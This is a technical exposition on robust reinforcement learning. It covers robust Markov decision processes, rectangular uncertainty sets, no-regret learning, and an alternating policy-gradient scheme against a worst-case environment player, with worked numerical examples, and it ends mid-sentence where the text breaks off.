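# Training robust policies by alternating policy gradient with a no-regret adversarial environment

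## Background: reinforcement learning against the worst environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Training adjusts the program's rule for choosing actions to maximize the total reward. Most training uses a simulator or recorded data, which seldom exactly match the world where the program later runs. Robust reinforcement learning aims to find rules that still earn a decent reward when the match is poor.

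One way to find robust policies is to treat training as a game over many rounds. In each round, a policy player adjusts the policy by a small step in the direction that raises its reward, and an environment player then changes the simulator, within fixed limits, to lower that reward. If both players learn well enough, in a sense that the theory of online learning makes exact, the policies from all the rounds, taken together, come close to the best worst-case reward that any policy could guarantee. *Solving Robust MDPs through No-Regret Dynamics* (Guha, 2023) applies this approach to Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning.

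### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward R(s) for being in state s, and a transition kernel W, where W(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The kernel represents the outside world and is often called "the environment". A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state.

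A policy running in an environment produces a random sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The return is the expected discounted reward along that sequence:

g(π, W) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away has about 35 percent of the weight of an immediate one. It is often handier to count visits to states than to follow sequences, and for this there is the state visitation distribution,

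d(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s),

which is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in state s. The return equals Σₛ d(s)R(s) divided by 1 − γ. Since d depends on the kernel as well as on the policy, the same policy in a changed environment can end up spending its time in quite different states.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, works with an example small enough to solve by hand. There is a start state, a good state G with reward 1 and a bad state B with reward 0. From the start, action a₁ leads to G with probability p and to B otherwise, while action a₂ has the odds reversed. From G or B the process goes back to the start whatever the action. A policy therefore comes down to one number x, the probability of taking a₁ at the start. Each trip reaches G with probability q = xp + (1 − x)(1 − p), and the return is γq/(1 − γ²), or 4.74q at γ = 0.9. If p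 = 0.9, the best policy always takes a₁ and earns 4.26. Its visitation distribution puts 0.526 on the start, 0.426 on G and 0.047 on B, and dividing 0.426 by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives the same 4.26. (Grand-Clément leaves the factor 1 − γ out of the visitation frequencies, so formulas from different authors can differ by that factor.)

### The robust problem

Suppose the simulator's value of p = 0.9 was wrong and the true value is 0.1. The policy that always takes a₁ then reaches G on only one trip in ten, and its return drops to 0.47. Nothing in training indicated the problem, because the policy was optimal in the simulator. The problem is worse in larger environments, because the kernel affects the return at every step and errors in its entries compound. A policy that performs well under an estimated kernel may therefore perform badly under a kernel close to it.

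In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) points out that planners estimate transition probabilities from historical data and then compute the optimal policy as if the estimates were exact, although that policy can be very sensitive to errors in them. Guha instead starts from reinforcement learning and cites five studies from 2018 to 2021 to support the observation that trained policies often underperform when the dynamics differ from those in training.

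The robust formulation replaces the single kernel with an uncertainty set 𝒲, the set of kernels against which the policy must hold up. It might contain every kernel whose entries all lie within some distance ε of the estimates, with a smaller ε for transitions that the data cover well. The robust value of a policy is its return under the worst kernel in 𝒲, and the robust problem is to find the policy for which this is highest:

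max over π of min over W ∈ 𝒲 of g(π, W)

The order matters in reading this. The policy comes first, and the worst kernel for that particular policy follows.

In the three-state example, let p lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Always taking a₁ has robust value 0, since p could be 0. Choosing between the two actions with a fair coin reaches G half the time for every p, which gives a robust value of 2.37, the highest possible. But this robust policy can earn less than a₁ when p is favourable. If p is 0.9, it still earns 2.37, while a₁ would earn 4.26. A larger uncertainty set generally increases this loss, so its size needs justification. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) justify it statistically. They use past observations to construct a region that contains the true kernel with probability 1 − β, and optimise the policy against that region. The policy then achieves at least its robust value with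 confidence 1 − β.

### Rectangular sets and dynamic programming

The difficulty of the robust problem depends mostly on the shape of 𝒲. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if it is a product 𝒲 = ∏ₛ 𝒲ₛ of separate sets, one for each state, where 𝒲ₛ contains the permitted transition probabilities out of state s for all actions jointly. The transition probabilities chosen at one state then do not restrict the choice at another. An (s,a)-rectangular set is a product of separate sets, one for each state-action pair. If one unknown quantity affects transitions out of several states, as wear in a robot's joint affects every movement, the set is neither s-rectangular nor (s,a)-rectangular.

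The three-state example is s-rectangular, because only the start state has any uncertainty, but it is not (s,a)-rectangular, because a single p governs both actions. If each action instead had its own probability of reaching G, anywhere between 0 and 1, the worst kernel would send both actions to B and every policy would have robust value 0. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) describes s-rectangular sets as less conservative than (s,a)-rectangular ones and the resulting policies as typically better. However, an optimal policy for an s-rectangular problem may have to randomise, as with the coin above, whereas (s,a)-rectangular problems always have a deterministic optimal policy.

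Rectangularity matters because it allows dynamic programming, the method of solving a long decision problem one state at a time. In an ordinary MDP, let V(s) be the best return obtainable from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation: V(s) is the reward at s plus γ times the expected V of the next state, under the best action. The robust version for an s-rectangular set puts a minimum inside the maximum:

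V(s) = R(s) + γ · max over π(·|s) of min over Wₛ ∈ 𝒲ₛ of Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ W(s′|s, a) V(s′)

The minimum over the whole kernel splits into a separate minimum at each state because the environment's choice at s does not limit its choices at other states. Equivalently, as Grand-Clément notes, finding the worst kernel for a fixed policy is itself an ordinary MDP, in which the "action" at s is the choice of an element of 𝒲ₛ. One can solve the equation by starting from any guess for V, computing the right-hand side, substituting the result for V and repeating. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9 about 22 passes are enough to reduce it tenfold.

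In the example, the best choice of x against the worst p reaches G half the time, so the recursion is V(start) = γ(½ + γV(start)), and its solution is again 2.37.

Work on uncertain kernels goes back to the 1970s, but the early algorithms needed far more computation than ordinary dynamic programming. Iyengar proved the robust Bellman equation for (s,a)-rectangular sets and identified rectangularity as the independence assumption on which it depends. Working independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, measured the distance from the estimated probabilities by relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and reduced each inner minimum to a search over one variable. Getting within ε of the optimum then takes only a factor of order log(1/ε) more computation than in the ordinary problem. They also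 proved that in the discounted problem the optimal value does not depend on which side moves first, or on whether the environment fixes its kernel once or changes it at every step. Wiesemann and colleagues, among others, extended the theory to s-rectangular sets, and the algorithms of Ho and colleagues now solve many such problems with only a logarithmic factor more time than an ordinary MDP takes.

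Convexity also matters here. Suppose that p in the example can only be 0 or 1. A policy with memory could toss the coin once, infer p from the result, and go to G on every later trip. Its guaranteed return would be 4.29, far above the 2.37 of any policy that looks only at the current state. If p can take any value from 0 to 1, that advantage disappears, because at p = ½ the two actions are identical and the policy has nothing to learn. For compact, convex, s-rectangular sets, some memoryless policy is always optimal.

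Dynamic programming cannot handle an uncertainty set that links the transitions of different states. Ho and colleagues cite a 2024 result that the two rectangular forms are essentially the only ones that permit dynamic programming in general. When uncertainty comes from a few shared causes, a modeller must either use another method or enlarge the set to a rectangular one, which produces a policy that also guards against combinations of transitions that cannot occur.

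### Policy gradient

Policy gradient methods make no use of a product structure. They write the policy as a function of a vector θ of adjustable numbers, which may be the action probabilities themselves or the weights of a neural network, and move θ a little at a time in the direction that raises the return fastest. That direction is

∇g(π, W) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d(s) Σₐ Q(s, a) ∇π(a|s),

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to θ and Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. In words: raise the probability of actions that lead to more reward than the alternatives, and do so most strongly in the states where the policy spends most of its time. The formula contains no derivative of d, even though changing the policy changes which states it visits. This makes the gradient practical to estimate from sampled runs.

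In the three-state example, the gradient with respect to x is 4.74(2p − 1), which does not depend on x. Repeated gradient steps therefore increase x to 1 if p is above ½ and decrease it to 0 if p is below ½. For example, the gradient is 3.79 at p = 0.9 and −3.79 at p = 0.1. At p = ½ the gradient is zero, so x stays at its starting value. Since no fixed p leads the method to the robust policy x = ½, the environment has to change during training.

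### Regret

Once the environment moves, the policy player has a different objective in every round, and "converging to the optimum" no longer has an obvious meaning. Online learning, the study of decisions made in sequence against changing losses, measures success by regret. Let ℓₜ be the loss function of round t and xₜ the player's choice. After T rounds,

regret = (1/T) [ Σₜ ℓₜ(xₜ) − min over x of Σₜ ℓₜ(x) ].

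This is the average loss minus the average loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. A learning rule is no-regret if, for every possible sequence of losses, this difference goes to zero or below as the number of rounds grows. Many authors omit the division by T and speak of total regret.

In the earlier example, suppose the loss is the probability of landing in B. The environment plays p = 0, 1, 0 over three rounds. The player starts with a₁ and then always takes the action that would have been best in the previous round.

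| Round | p | Loss of a₁ | Loss of a₂ | Player's action | Player's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | a₁ | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | a₂ | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | a₁ | 1 |

The player loses 3 in total. Taking a₂ throughout would have lost 1, so the regret is (3 − 1)/3 = ⅔. If the alternation continues, the player keeps losing every round while either fixed action loses only about half of them, and the regret approaches ½. Choosing the action that did best in the last round is therefore not a no-regret rule. The fair coin does better on this sequence, with an expected loss of 1.5 and a regret of ⅙, but it fails if p stays at 0, because it then loses ½ per round on average while a₂ loses nothing.

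If the losses are convex, small gradient steps work where both of these fail. When the gradients have size at most G and any two permitted choices are at most D apart, a suitable step size keeps the average regret to at most GD/√T. In the example both constants are 1, so after 100 rounds the average regret is at most 0.1, whatever the environment does.

### From repeated games to robust policies

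Researchers used regret to solve games before they used it in robust optimisation. Hannan and Blackwell devised no-regret learning rules in the 1950s, and Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, showed unusually clearly how such rules can solve games. Their learner plays a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is the other's gain, by choosing rows from a table of losses with n rows. It keeps a weight on each row, chooses rows with probability proportional to weight, and after each round shrinks the weights of the rows that would have done badly. Its average regret over T rounds is of order √(ln n / T), even if the opponent sees the learner's probabilities before moving.

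Freund and Schapire consider an opponent who always makes the most damaging reply. They show that averaging the learner's probabilities over all rounds gives a nearly optimal strategy, whose loss exceeds the value of the game by at most the regret, whatever the opponent does. The argument also gives a short proof of von Neumann's minmax theorem, which states that it makes no difference who moves first in such a game. It relies on the loss being linear in the learner's probabilities, which makes the loss of the average strategy equal to the average loss.

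Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues (2014), in *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning*, applied the method to robust optimisation, where a solution x must satisfy constraints f(x, u) ≤ 0 for every value of some noise u in an uncertainty set. The robust version of a problem often belongs to a harder class than the original and needs a slower solver. Their scheme uses only a solver for the original problem, with the noise held fixed. In each round, it moves the noise by a gradient step towards violating the constraints, then calls the solver to find an x that satisfies them under the new noise. After about G²D²/ε² rounds, the average of all the solutions violates no constraint by more than 2ε. This requires f to be convex in x, so that the solutions can be averaged, and concave in u over a convex set, so that the regret of the noise stays low. A variant allows a non-convex uncertainty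 set, but requires f to be linear in u and assumes a subroutine that can find near-worst noise. It runs this subroutine on all past rounds plus a random perturbation.

Solving a full optimisation problem in every round still took most of the computation. *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan, 2016) recasts the scheme as a game in which both players take gradient-type steps, which need little computation, without increasing the number of rounds. In the paper's experiments on portfolio problems, the gradient steps were faster than full solvers on large instances but slower on small ones.

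Guha applies the game to robust MDPs. In each round, the policy player moves first, choosing a policy π, and has loss −g(π, W). The environment player sees π before choosing a kernel W and has loss g(π, W). The policies' average shortfall in robust value is then at most the sum of the two players' regrets. This bound holds for an uncertainty set of any shape. Guha assumes only that the set is convex and derives an error that shrinks like 1/√T over T rounds.

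The earlier work carries over only in part, because the return is in general neither concave in the policy nor convex in the kernel. When a policy passes through several uncertain states, the return contains products of the probabilities at those states, and these products break both properties. The bound GD/√T for gradient steps therefore no longer applies directly, and a policy made by averaging action probabilities may not earn the average return. Guha instead uses learning rules for nonconvex losses. These rules assume an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that returns a near-global optimum of any function it receives, and Guha argues that plain gradient steps can serve as this oracle for both players. The argument must rely on more than convexity of the uncertainty set, because finding the worst kernel in a general convex set is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known or expected.

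## The alternating scheme and why low regret gives a robust policy

Guha's training scheme, Algorithm 1 in the paper, repeats the same exchange between the policy player and the environment player for T rounds. Each player can use any learning rule. The rules determine how small the regrets become, but the same four-line proof that low regret gives a robust policy applies to all of them.

### One round of training

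Round t goes as follows:

1. The policy player chooses a policy πₜ, using what it has recorded about the environments W₁, …, Wₜ₋₁ of earlier rounds.
2. The environment player sees πₜ and then chooses a kernel Wₜ from the uncertainty set 𝒲.
3. Both players suffer their losses, −g(πₜ, Wₜ) and g(πₜ, Wₜ), and record the outcome. The policy player keeps Wₜ, from which it can compute the return of any other policy in that environment. The environment player keeps πₜ, from which it can compute the return of that policy under any other kernel.

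A record of the returns alone would not be enough, because regret compares a player's choices with choices it did not make.

One round may involve a lot of computation. The policy player might take a single gradient step or optimise against all the earlier environments at once, as in follow the perturbed leader (FTPL), which adds random noise to the objective before optimising. The environment player might change the last kernel slightly or search the whole of 𝒲 for the worst one.

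### Why the environment moves second

*Follow the Perturbed Leader* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2020) describes the standard online learning setting, in which the two sides move simultaneously and then observe each other's choice. In this setting, an environment player has to guess the next policy from the earlier ones. If it only replies to the previous policy, it can lose every time, as in the three-round table above.

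In Algorithm 1 the environment player can instead make a best response, choosing the kernel that gives πₜ its lowest return. Then g(πₜ, Wₜ) ≤ g(πₜ, W) for every W in 𝒲. Averaging over the rounds shows that no fixed kernel would have done better, so the environment player's regret is zero or negative. Wang, Abernethy and Levy (2021) prove this in *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* for a game with the same alternating rounds, which they use to study convex optimisation. Guha adds that if the search is imperfect but each kernel gives a return within α of the lowest possible, the regret is at most α.

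Taking turns can speed up learning even when neither player computes a best response. Superhuman poker programs trained this way before anyone could explain why it worked so well. *Alternating Regret for Online Convex Optimization* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that in zero-sum games with convex losses for both players, taking turns can reduce the error at a rate of about 1/T^(2/3) after T rounds, compared with the usual 1/√T for simultaneous play. *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games* (Tao and Zheng, 2026) improves this to (log d)/T for games where each player has at most d actions. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as many rounds, compared with a hundred times as many at 1/√T. Both results require convex losses, so they do not extend to MDPs in general.

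Moving first can put the policy player at a disadvantage when its losses are non-convex, although with convex losses the bound GD/√T holds even if the environment player sees the policy before replying. Suggala and Netrapalli note that no deterministic rule can guarantee that average regret goes to zero when losses are non-convex. The policy player has to choose at random, and this protects it only if the environment player cannot see which policy was drawn. An environment player that sees the drawn policy can reply as if there had been no randomness, so a regret bound proved for simultaneous play, such as the standard one for FTPL, does not automatically apply to the policy player in Algorithm 1.

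*Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) reverses the order. The adversary first puts weights on a list of m loss functions with values between 0 and 1, and the learner then uses a solver to find the best solution for the weighted mix. If the solver is exact, a random draw from the T solutions has a worst-case expected loss at most √(2 log m / T) above the best that any single solution can guarantee. For a robust MDP, this order would require finding the best policy against a weighted mix of environments in every round. Guha's order requires finding the worst environment for one known policy, which means solving an ordinary MDP if the uncertainty set is rectangular.

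### The regret inequality

Let v* be the best robust value that any single policy achieves, and let π* be a policy that achieves it. Write A for the average return during training:

A = (1/T) Σₜ g(πₜ, Wₜ)

As averages over the T rounds, the two regrets are

Reg_W = A − min over W ∈ 𝒲 of (1/T) Σₜ g(πₜ, W)

Reg_π = max over π of (1/T) Σₜ g(π, Wₜ) − A

Guha's Theorem 4.1 concerns the worst-case average return of the sequence π₁, …, π_T, which is the minimum in the definition of Reg_W. Call it M. The theorem states that

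M ≥ v* − Reg_π − Reg_W

and the proof is as follows.

| Line | Reason |
|---|---|
| M = A − Reg_W | This is the definition of Reg_W, rearranged. |
| A = max over π of (1/T) Σₜ g(π, Wₜ) − Reg_π | This is the definition of Reg_π, rearranged. |
| max over π of (1/T) Σₜ g(π, Wₜ) ≥ (1/T) Σₜ g(π*, Wₜ) | The best policy in hindsight does at least as well as π*. |
| (1/T) Σₜ g(π*, Wₜ) ≥ v* | Every Wₜ belongs to 𝒲, and π* earns at least v* in every environment in 𝒲. |

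Substituting each line into the one above it gives the inequality. The paper's statement calls the regrets averages but defines them as sums, and it divides by T although the sums run over T + 1 rounds, from t = 0 to T. Neither slip affects the argument once both regrets are defined as averages over the same rounds.

Consider a mixture policy that draws one of the T policies uniformly at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Its expected return in an environment W is (1/T) Σₜ g(πₜ, W), so M is its robust value. There are other ways to deploy the sequence, but the theorem applies most directly to this one.

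The proof doesn't use convexity, so it would work for any function of two variables whose minima and maxima exist. Wang and colleagues prove the same bound for convex games. Their proof differs mainly in using Jensen's inequality to replace the average payoff of the iterates with the payoff of the average iterate, and it needs convexity only for this step. Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan (2018), in *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle*, avoid this step in non-convex games by drawing a round at random and using the choices made in that round, so their guarantee holds in expectation.

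A small non-convex example illustrates the inequality. A policy passes through two uncertain states in a row. In each, action 1 succeeds with probability w and action 2 with probability 1 − w, with the same w in both states. The policy earns 1 if it succeeds twice and nothing otherwise, without discounting. The environment may choose only w = 0 or w = 1, so 𝒲 is not convex. The best single policy tosses a fair coin in each state, and its robust value is ¼.

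Now suppose training lasts two rounds and produces the policies "always action 1" and "always action 2". The environment replies with w = 0 and then w = 1, so both policies earn nothing and A = 0. Under either fixed w, one of the two policies would have succeeded, so M = ½ and Reg_W = −½. Taking action 1 throughout would have succeeded in one of the two environments, so Reg_π = ½. The regrets cancel, and the theorem guarantees a robust value of at least ¼ for the mixture. Its actual robust value is ½, because each of its policies takes the same action in both states, whereas tossing a separate coin in each state would give matching actions only half the time.

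### One fixed environment for the whole sequence

In the definition of M, a single kernel W faces all T policies. If the adversary could instead choose the environment after learning which policy had been drawn, the mixture's expected return would be the average of the policies' separate robust values, which is never higher than M.

The theorem can be strengthened to cover this case if the environment player's best responses are exact. Each g(πₜ, Wₜ) is then the robust value of πₜ, so A is the average of the individual policies' robust values. The last three lines of the proof give A ≥ v* − Reg_π, so at least one policy in the sequence has a robust value of at least v* − Reg_π.

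This conclusion is strong, but it requires a lot of the policy player. Chen and colleagues prove that finding a single near-optimal robust solution is NP-hard for non-convex losses in general, even with a perfect solver for every weighted mix of the losses. We therefore can't expect any efficient rule, even with such a solver, to keep regret low on all non-convex losses against an environment that sees each choice and plays an exact best response. A policy player that does keep regret low must be relying on some special structure of its problem.

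Reg_π compares the policy player with the best fixed policy against the kernels W₁, …, W_T that the environment actually chose, even though a different policy would have provoked different replies. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) calls this quantity external regret and contrasts it with policy regret, which takes the changed replies into account. ("Policy regret" can refer to any learner, not just the policy player here.) Low external regret is still sufficient in this game because, against exact best responses, average policy regret is v* − A, and the bound A ≥ v* − Reg_π means that external regret is at least as large.

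### A worked example with two actions

The smallest useful example has one state and two actions. Action 1 wins 1 with probability w, action 2 wins 2 with probability 1 − w, and the environment chooses w anywhere between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that the policy takes action 1. (In the earlier three-state example, p belonged to the environment.) There is only one decision, so the return is

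g(p, w) = pw + 2(1 − p)(1 − w)

For a fixed p, this is a straight line in w with slope 3p − 2. If p is below ⅔, the line falls and the worst environment is w = 1, where the policy earns p. If p is above ⅔, the line rises and the worst environment is w = 0, where the policy earns 2(1 − p). At p = ⅔ the line is flat and the policy earns ⅔ for every w. The best robust value is therefore v* = ⅔.

The gradient of the return with respect to p is 3w − 2, which is 1 when w = 1 and −2 when w = 0. Suppose the policy player starts at p = 0.5 and moves by 0.1 times the gradient after each round, while the environment player makes exact best responses.

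| Round | p | Best response w | Return | Gradient | Next p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | −2 | 0.5 |

The policy returns to 0.5 after three rounds and repeats this cycle for as long as training continues, so it never settles at ⅔.

The regrets over one cycle are easy to compute:

- **Average return.** The three returns add up to 1.7, so A = 0.567.
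- **Environment player.** The three policies take action 1 with an average probability of 0.6. The return is linear in p, so the mixture earns g(0.6, w), which is lowest at w = 1. Hence M = 0.6 and Reg_W = 0.567 − 0.6 = −0.033. The regret is negative because the environment player could change its reply when p rose to 0.7, and no fixed w can do that.
- **Policy player.** The environments average w = ⅔, and at that value every policy earns ⅔. Hence Reg_π = 0.667 − 0.567 = 0.100.

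The regrets sum to 0.067, which equals the mixture's shortfall, 0.667 − 0.6. The bound is exact here because the environments average to the one value of w at which no policy can earn more than v*. It is looser at other points in the cycle. After four rounds, for example, the regrets sum to 0.175 and the shortfall is 0.092.

More rounds at the same step size do not help, because the regrets after 300 rounds are the same as after three. Over a complete cycle of gradient ascent, the policy player's average regret equals half the step size times the average squared gradient, here 0.05 × (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 0.1. With a step size of 0.01, the policy climbs for 15 rounds and then cycles through 0.65, 0.66 and 0.67, and the shortfall over a cycle drops to 0.0067. For the error to go to zero, the step size must shrink as the number of rounds grows.

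Theorem 4.1 bounds only an average over all the rounds, so it does not imply that the policies of later rounds become "more and more robust", as Guha describes them. In the example, the policy in round 300 is p = 0.7, the same as in round 3, and the policy in round 301 is worse.

The example also shows the benefit of letting the environment player see the current policy. Suppose it replies to the previous round's policy instead, starting with w = 1. The policy then cycles through 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The average is still 0.6, so the mixture has the same robust value as before. But the policy varies more, and the robust values of the individual policies average 0.517, down from 0.567.

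### Measured regrets as a certificate

Theorem 4.1 is usually combined with a proof that some learning rule has low regret, but it is also useful without such a proof, because one can measure both regrets after training. Let U be the highest average return that any single policy could have earned in the environments W₁, …, W_T. Then Reg_π + Reg_W = U − M, and the proof of the theorem shows that v* ≤ U. The mixture guarantees M and no single policy can guarantee more than U, so the mixture's shortfall is at most U − M. In the example, someone who did not know the optimum could still report that the mixture guarantees 0.6 and that no policy guarantees more than 0.667. These bounds hold however the two players chose their moves, even if they used rules with no proven regret bound.

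The certificate requires two optimisations over the finished sequence, and both must be global:

- **For M**, one has to find the single kernel that is worst for all T policies together. A search that stops at a merely bad kernel overestimates M. In the example, a search that stopped at w = 0 would report 0.8, which is more than any policy can guarantee.
- **For U**, one has to find the single policy that is best on average across all T environments. A search that stops early underestimates U.

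Both errors make the regrets look smaller than they are, so an inexact certificate tends to overstate the guarantee. A solver with a proven error bound is acceptable if one subtracts that bound from M and adds it to U. Estimating returns from sampled episodes adds a statistical error, which needs the same treatment.

Neither problem is an ordinary MDP, even for a rectangular set. The T policies visit different states, so the kernel that is worst for them together cannot be found from one next-state value per state. Finding U is hard for the same reason, with T environments in place of T policies. Both quantities have safe substitutes. If every best response came within α of the worst return, then M is at least A − α, and A is already known from training. U can be replaced by the best return under any single kernel in 𝒲, found by solving the ordinary MDP which that kernel defines, because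 no policy's robust value can exceed that return.

The quality of this second substitute depends heavily on the kernel. In the example, w = 0 gives an upper bound of 2 and w = 1 gives 1, but the average of the environments played, w = ⅔, gives the exact value ⅔. Averaging the kernels is permitted when 𝒲 is convex, because the average then also belongs to 𝒲. With ⅔ as the upper bound and A as the lower bound, the shortfall is guaranteed to be at most 0.1, compared with the true 0.067.

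In experiments on a small grid world, Guha measures the robustness of each round's policy by computing the transition matrix that minimises its expected reward. This gives each policy's robust value, provided that the minimisation is global. Guha uses SciPy's constrained optimisation routines, which normally guarantee only a local minimum when the objective is non-convex. A certificate would also require an upper bound on v* and a proof that no worse matrix exists.

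## Defining the uncertainty set and finding its worst environment

The designer must decide which kernels belong to the uncertainty set 𝒲 before training starts. If the set is rectangular, the environment player can find the worst kernel by dynamic programming. In other convex sets, an efficient search can stop at a kernel that is far from the worst, which makes the policy look more robust than it is.

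### Choosing the set

Most uncertainty sets contain every kernel close to an estimate Ŵ. Grand-Clément describes the usual form, in which each state has its own radius and the transition probabilities out of that state may differ from the estimates by at most that radius. Such a set is s-rectangular. The modeller must also choose how to measure the difference.

One common measure is the ℓ₁ distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Suppose an action leads to three states with estimated probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, from which the policy then earns 10, 5 and 0. With a radius of 0.2, the environment can move 0.1 of probability from one state to another, because the move changes two entries by 0.1 each. The worst choice moves it from the best state to the worst, which lowers the expected future return from 6.5 to 5.5.

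Relative entropy, Σ W(s′) log(W(s′)/Ŵ(s′)), leads to a different kind of worst case. The worst kernel in a relative-entropy ball multiplies each estimated probability by exp(−V(s′)/λ) and rescales them to sum to one, where V(s′) is the return from s′ onwards and the radius determines λ. Every good outcome becomes somewhat less likely, but a transition with an estimated probability of zero stays impossible. Relative entropy therefore suits a simulator that has the right list of possible transitions but doubtful frequencies, and is a poor choice if the data may have missed a rare transition. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) uses one relative-entropy ball for each state-action pair and proves that, for any fixed policy, some single kernel is then the worst.

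A modeller who knows where the uncertainty comes from can instead vary a few parameters of the simulator. In *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) write the kernel as an affine function of a vector of q parameters that ranges over a convex set. This form can rule out impossible transitions and force two transitions to have the same probability. It also keeps the set of kernels convex. But a physical quantity such as friction usually affects the transition probabilities nonlinearly, so a convex range of frictions can produce a non-convex set of kernels.

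The uncertainty set can also be built by mixing several simulators. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) studies s-rectangular sets inside the convex hull of a few kernels that the algorithm can only sample from. About 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate a policy's robust value to within ε, regardless of the number of states. The set must let the mixture vary from state to state, because requiring the same mixture in every state generally makes the set no longer s-rectangular.

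Statistical considerations also tend to favour non-rectangular sets. Li and colleagues point out that, for large samples, the smallest confidence sets around a maximum-likelihood estimate of the kernel are ellipsoids that link the errors in different states. Unlike a rectangular set, an ellipsoid leaves out kernels in which every estimate is wrong by its maximum amount at once, which is very unlikely to happen.

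Guha's grid-world experiments use a simpler non-rectangular set. The grid has 25 states and four actions, and the set contains every transition matrix within ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ distance τ of a randomly generated one, with τ between 0.1 and 0.5. The whole matrix shares one radius. If the norm covers all the entries and the ℓ₁ radius is 0.5, an environment that moves 0.25 of probability at one state-action pair cannot change the probabilities at any other pair.

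### The cost of making a set rectangular

The rectangular hull of a set is the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Replacing 𝒲 with its hull to allow dynamic programming gives a guarantee that is still valid but may be much too pessimistic.

In the earlier two-action example, where action 1 wins with probability w and action 2 with probability 1 − w, the best robust value is ⅔. The (s,a)-rectangular hull gives each action its own w, so the environment can choose w = 0 for action 1 and w = 1 for action 2, and neither action ever wins. Every policy then has a robust value of 0, which leaves no basis for choosing among them. The s-rectangular hull would not have lowered the best robust value, because the example has only one state.

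The loss can grow with the number of states. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares an ℓ₂ ball of kernels with its rectangular hulls and finds that the share of the hull's volume inside the ball shrinks exponentially with the number of states. Similarly, a circle fills 79 percent of the square around it, while a ten-dimensional sphere fills only 0.25 percent of its cube. Most of the cube's volume is near its corners, where many coordinates are near their extremes at once. Volume does not translate directly into lost return, but the worst kernel in the hull is often at one of these corners.

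For some non-rectangular sets, replacing the set with its (s,a)-rectangular hull does not change any policy's robust value. Grand-Clément discusses factor models, in which every row of the kernel is a fixed weighted average of a few uncertain distributions that vary independently of one another. The hull preserves robust values for these models if the reward does not depend on the next state, as with R(s) here. If the reward does depend on the next state, finding a policy's robust value is NP-hard even with a single factor.

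### The gradient of the return with respect to the kernel

When the hull is too pessimistic, the environment player has to search 𝒲 itself. Guha's method is gradient descent on the kernel, which requires the derivative of the return with respect to W. For a fixed policy, the value of a state satisfies

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ W(s′|s, a) V(s′).

A small change in the kernel affects V(s) in two ways. It changes the probabilities of the next states, and it changes the values of those next states. The product rule gives one term for each:

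∇V(s) = γ Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ V(s′) ∇W(s′|s, a) + γ Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ W(s′|s, a) ∇V(s′)

The second term contains the same unknown gradient one step later, so one can substitute the formula into itself repeatedly. Each substitution adds the direct effect at the next state along the path, discounted by another factor of γ. The total weight on state s is its expected number of discounted visits, d(s)/(1 − γ), where d now averages over a distribution μ of starting states. Hence

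∇g(π, W) = γ/(1 − γ) · Σₛ d(s) Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′ V(s′) ∇W(s′|s, a).

To lower the return, the environment should therefore move probability from high-value next states to low-value ones, most strongly in states the policy visits often. Li and colleagues derive an equivalent formula with the immediate reward added to γV(s′). The added reward makes no difference because the changes in the transition probabilities from any state-action pair sum to zero. Guha omits the leading factor γ in Lemma 5.2, which changes the length of the gradient but not its direction.

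Projected gradient descent repeats three operations:

1. Compute V and d for the current kernel by solving two systems of linear equations.
2. Subtract a step size β times the gradient from W.
3. Replace the result with the nearest kernel in 𝒲.

The third operation is projection, which replaces the result of a step with the nearest point in the uncertainty set. Without it, a step could produce negative probabilities or leave the set. If the set is convex, the nearest point is unique and a convex solver can find it. Faster specialised methods exist for ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ balls.

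Descent stops at a stationary point, a kernel from which no small move within 𝒲 lowers the return to first order. Since the return is not convex in the kernel, a stationary point need not be the worst kernel. Guha excludes bad stationary points by appealing to gradient dominance. A function f on a set 𝒳 is gradient-dominated with constant K if, at every x,

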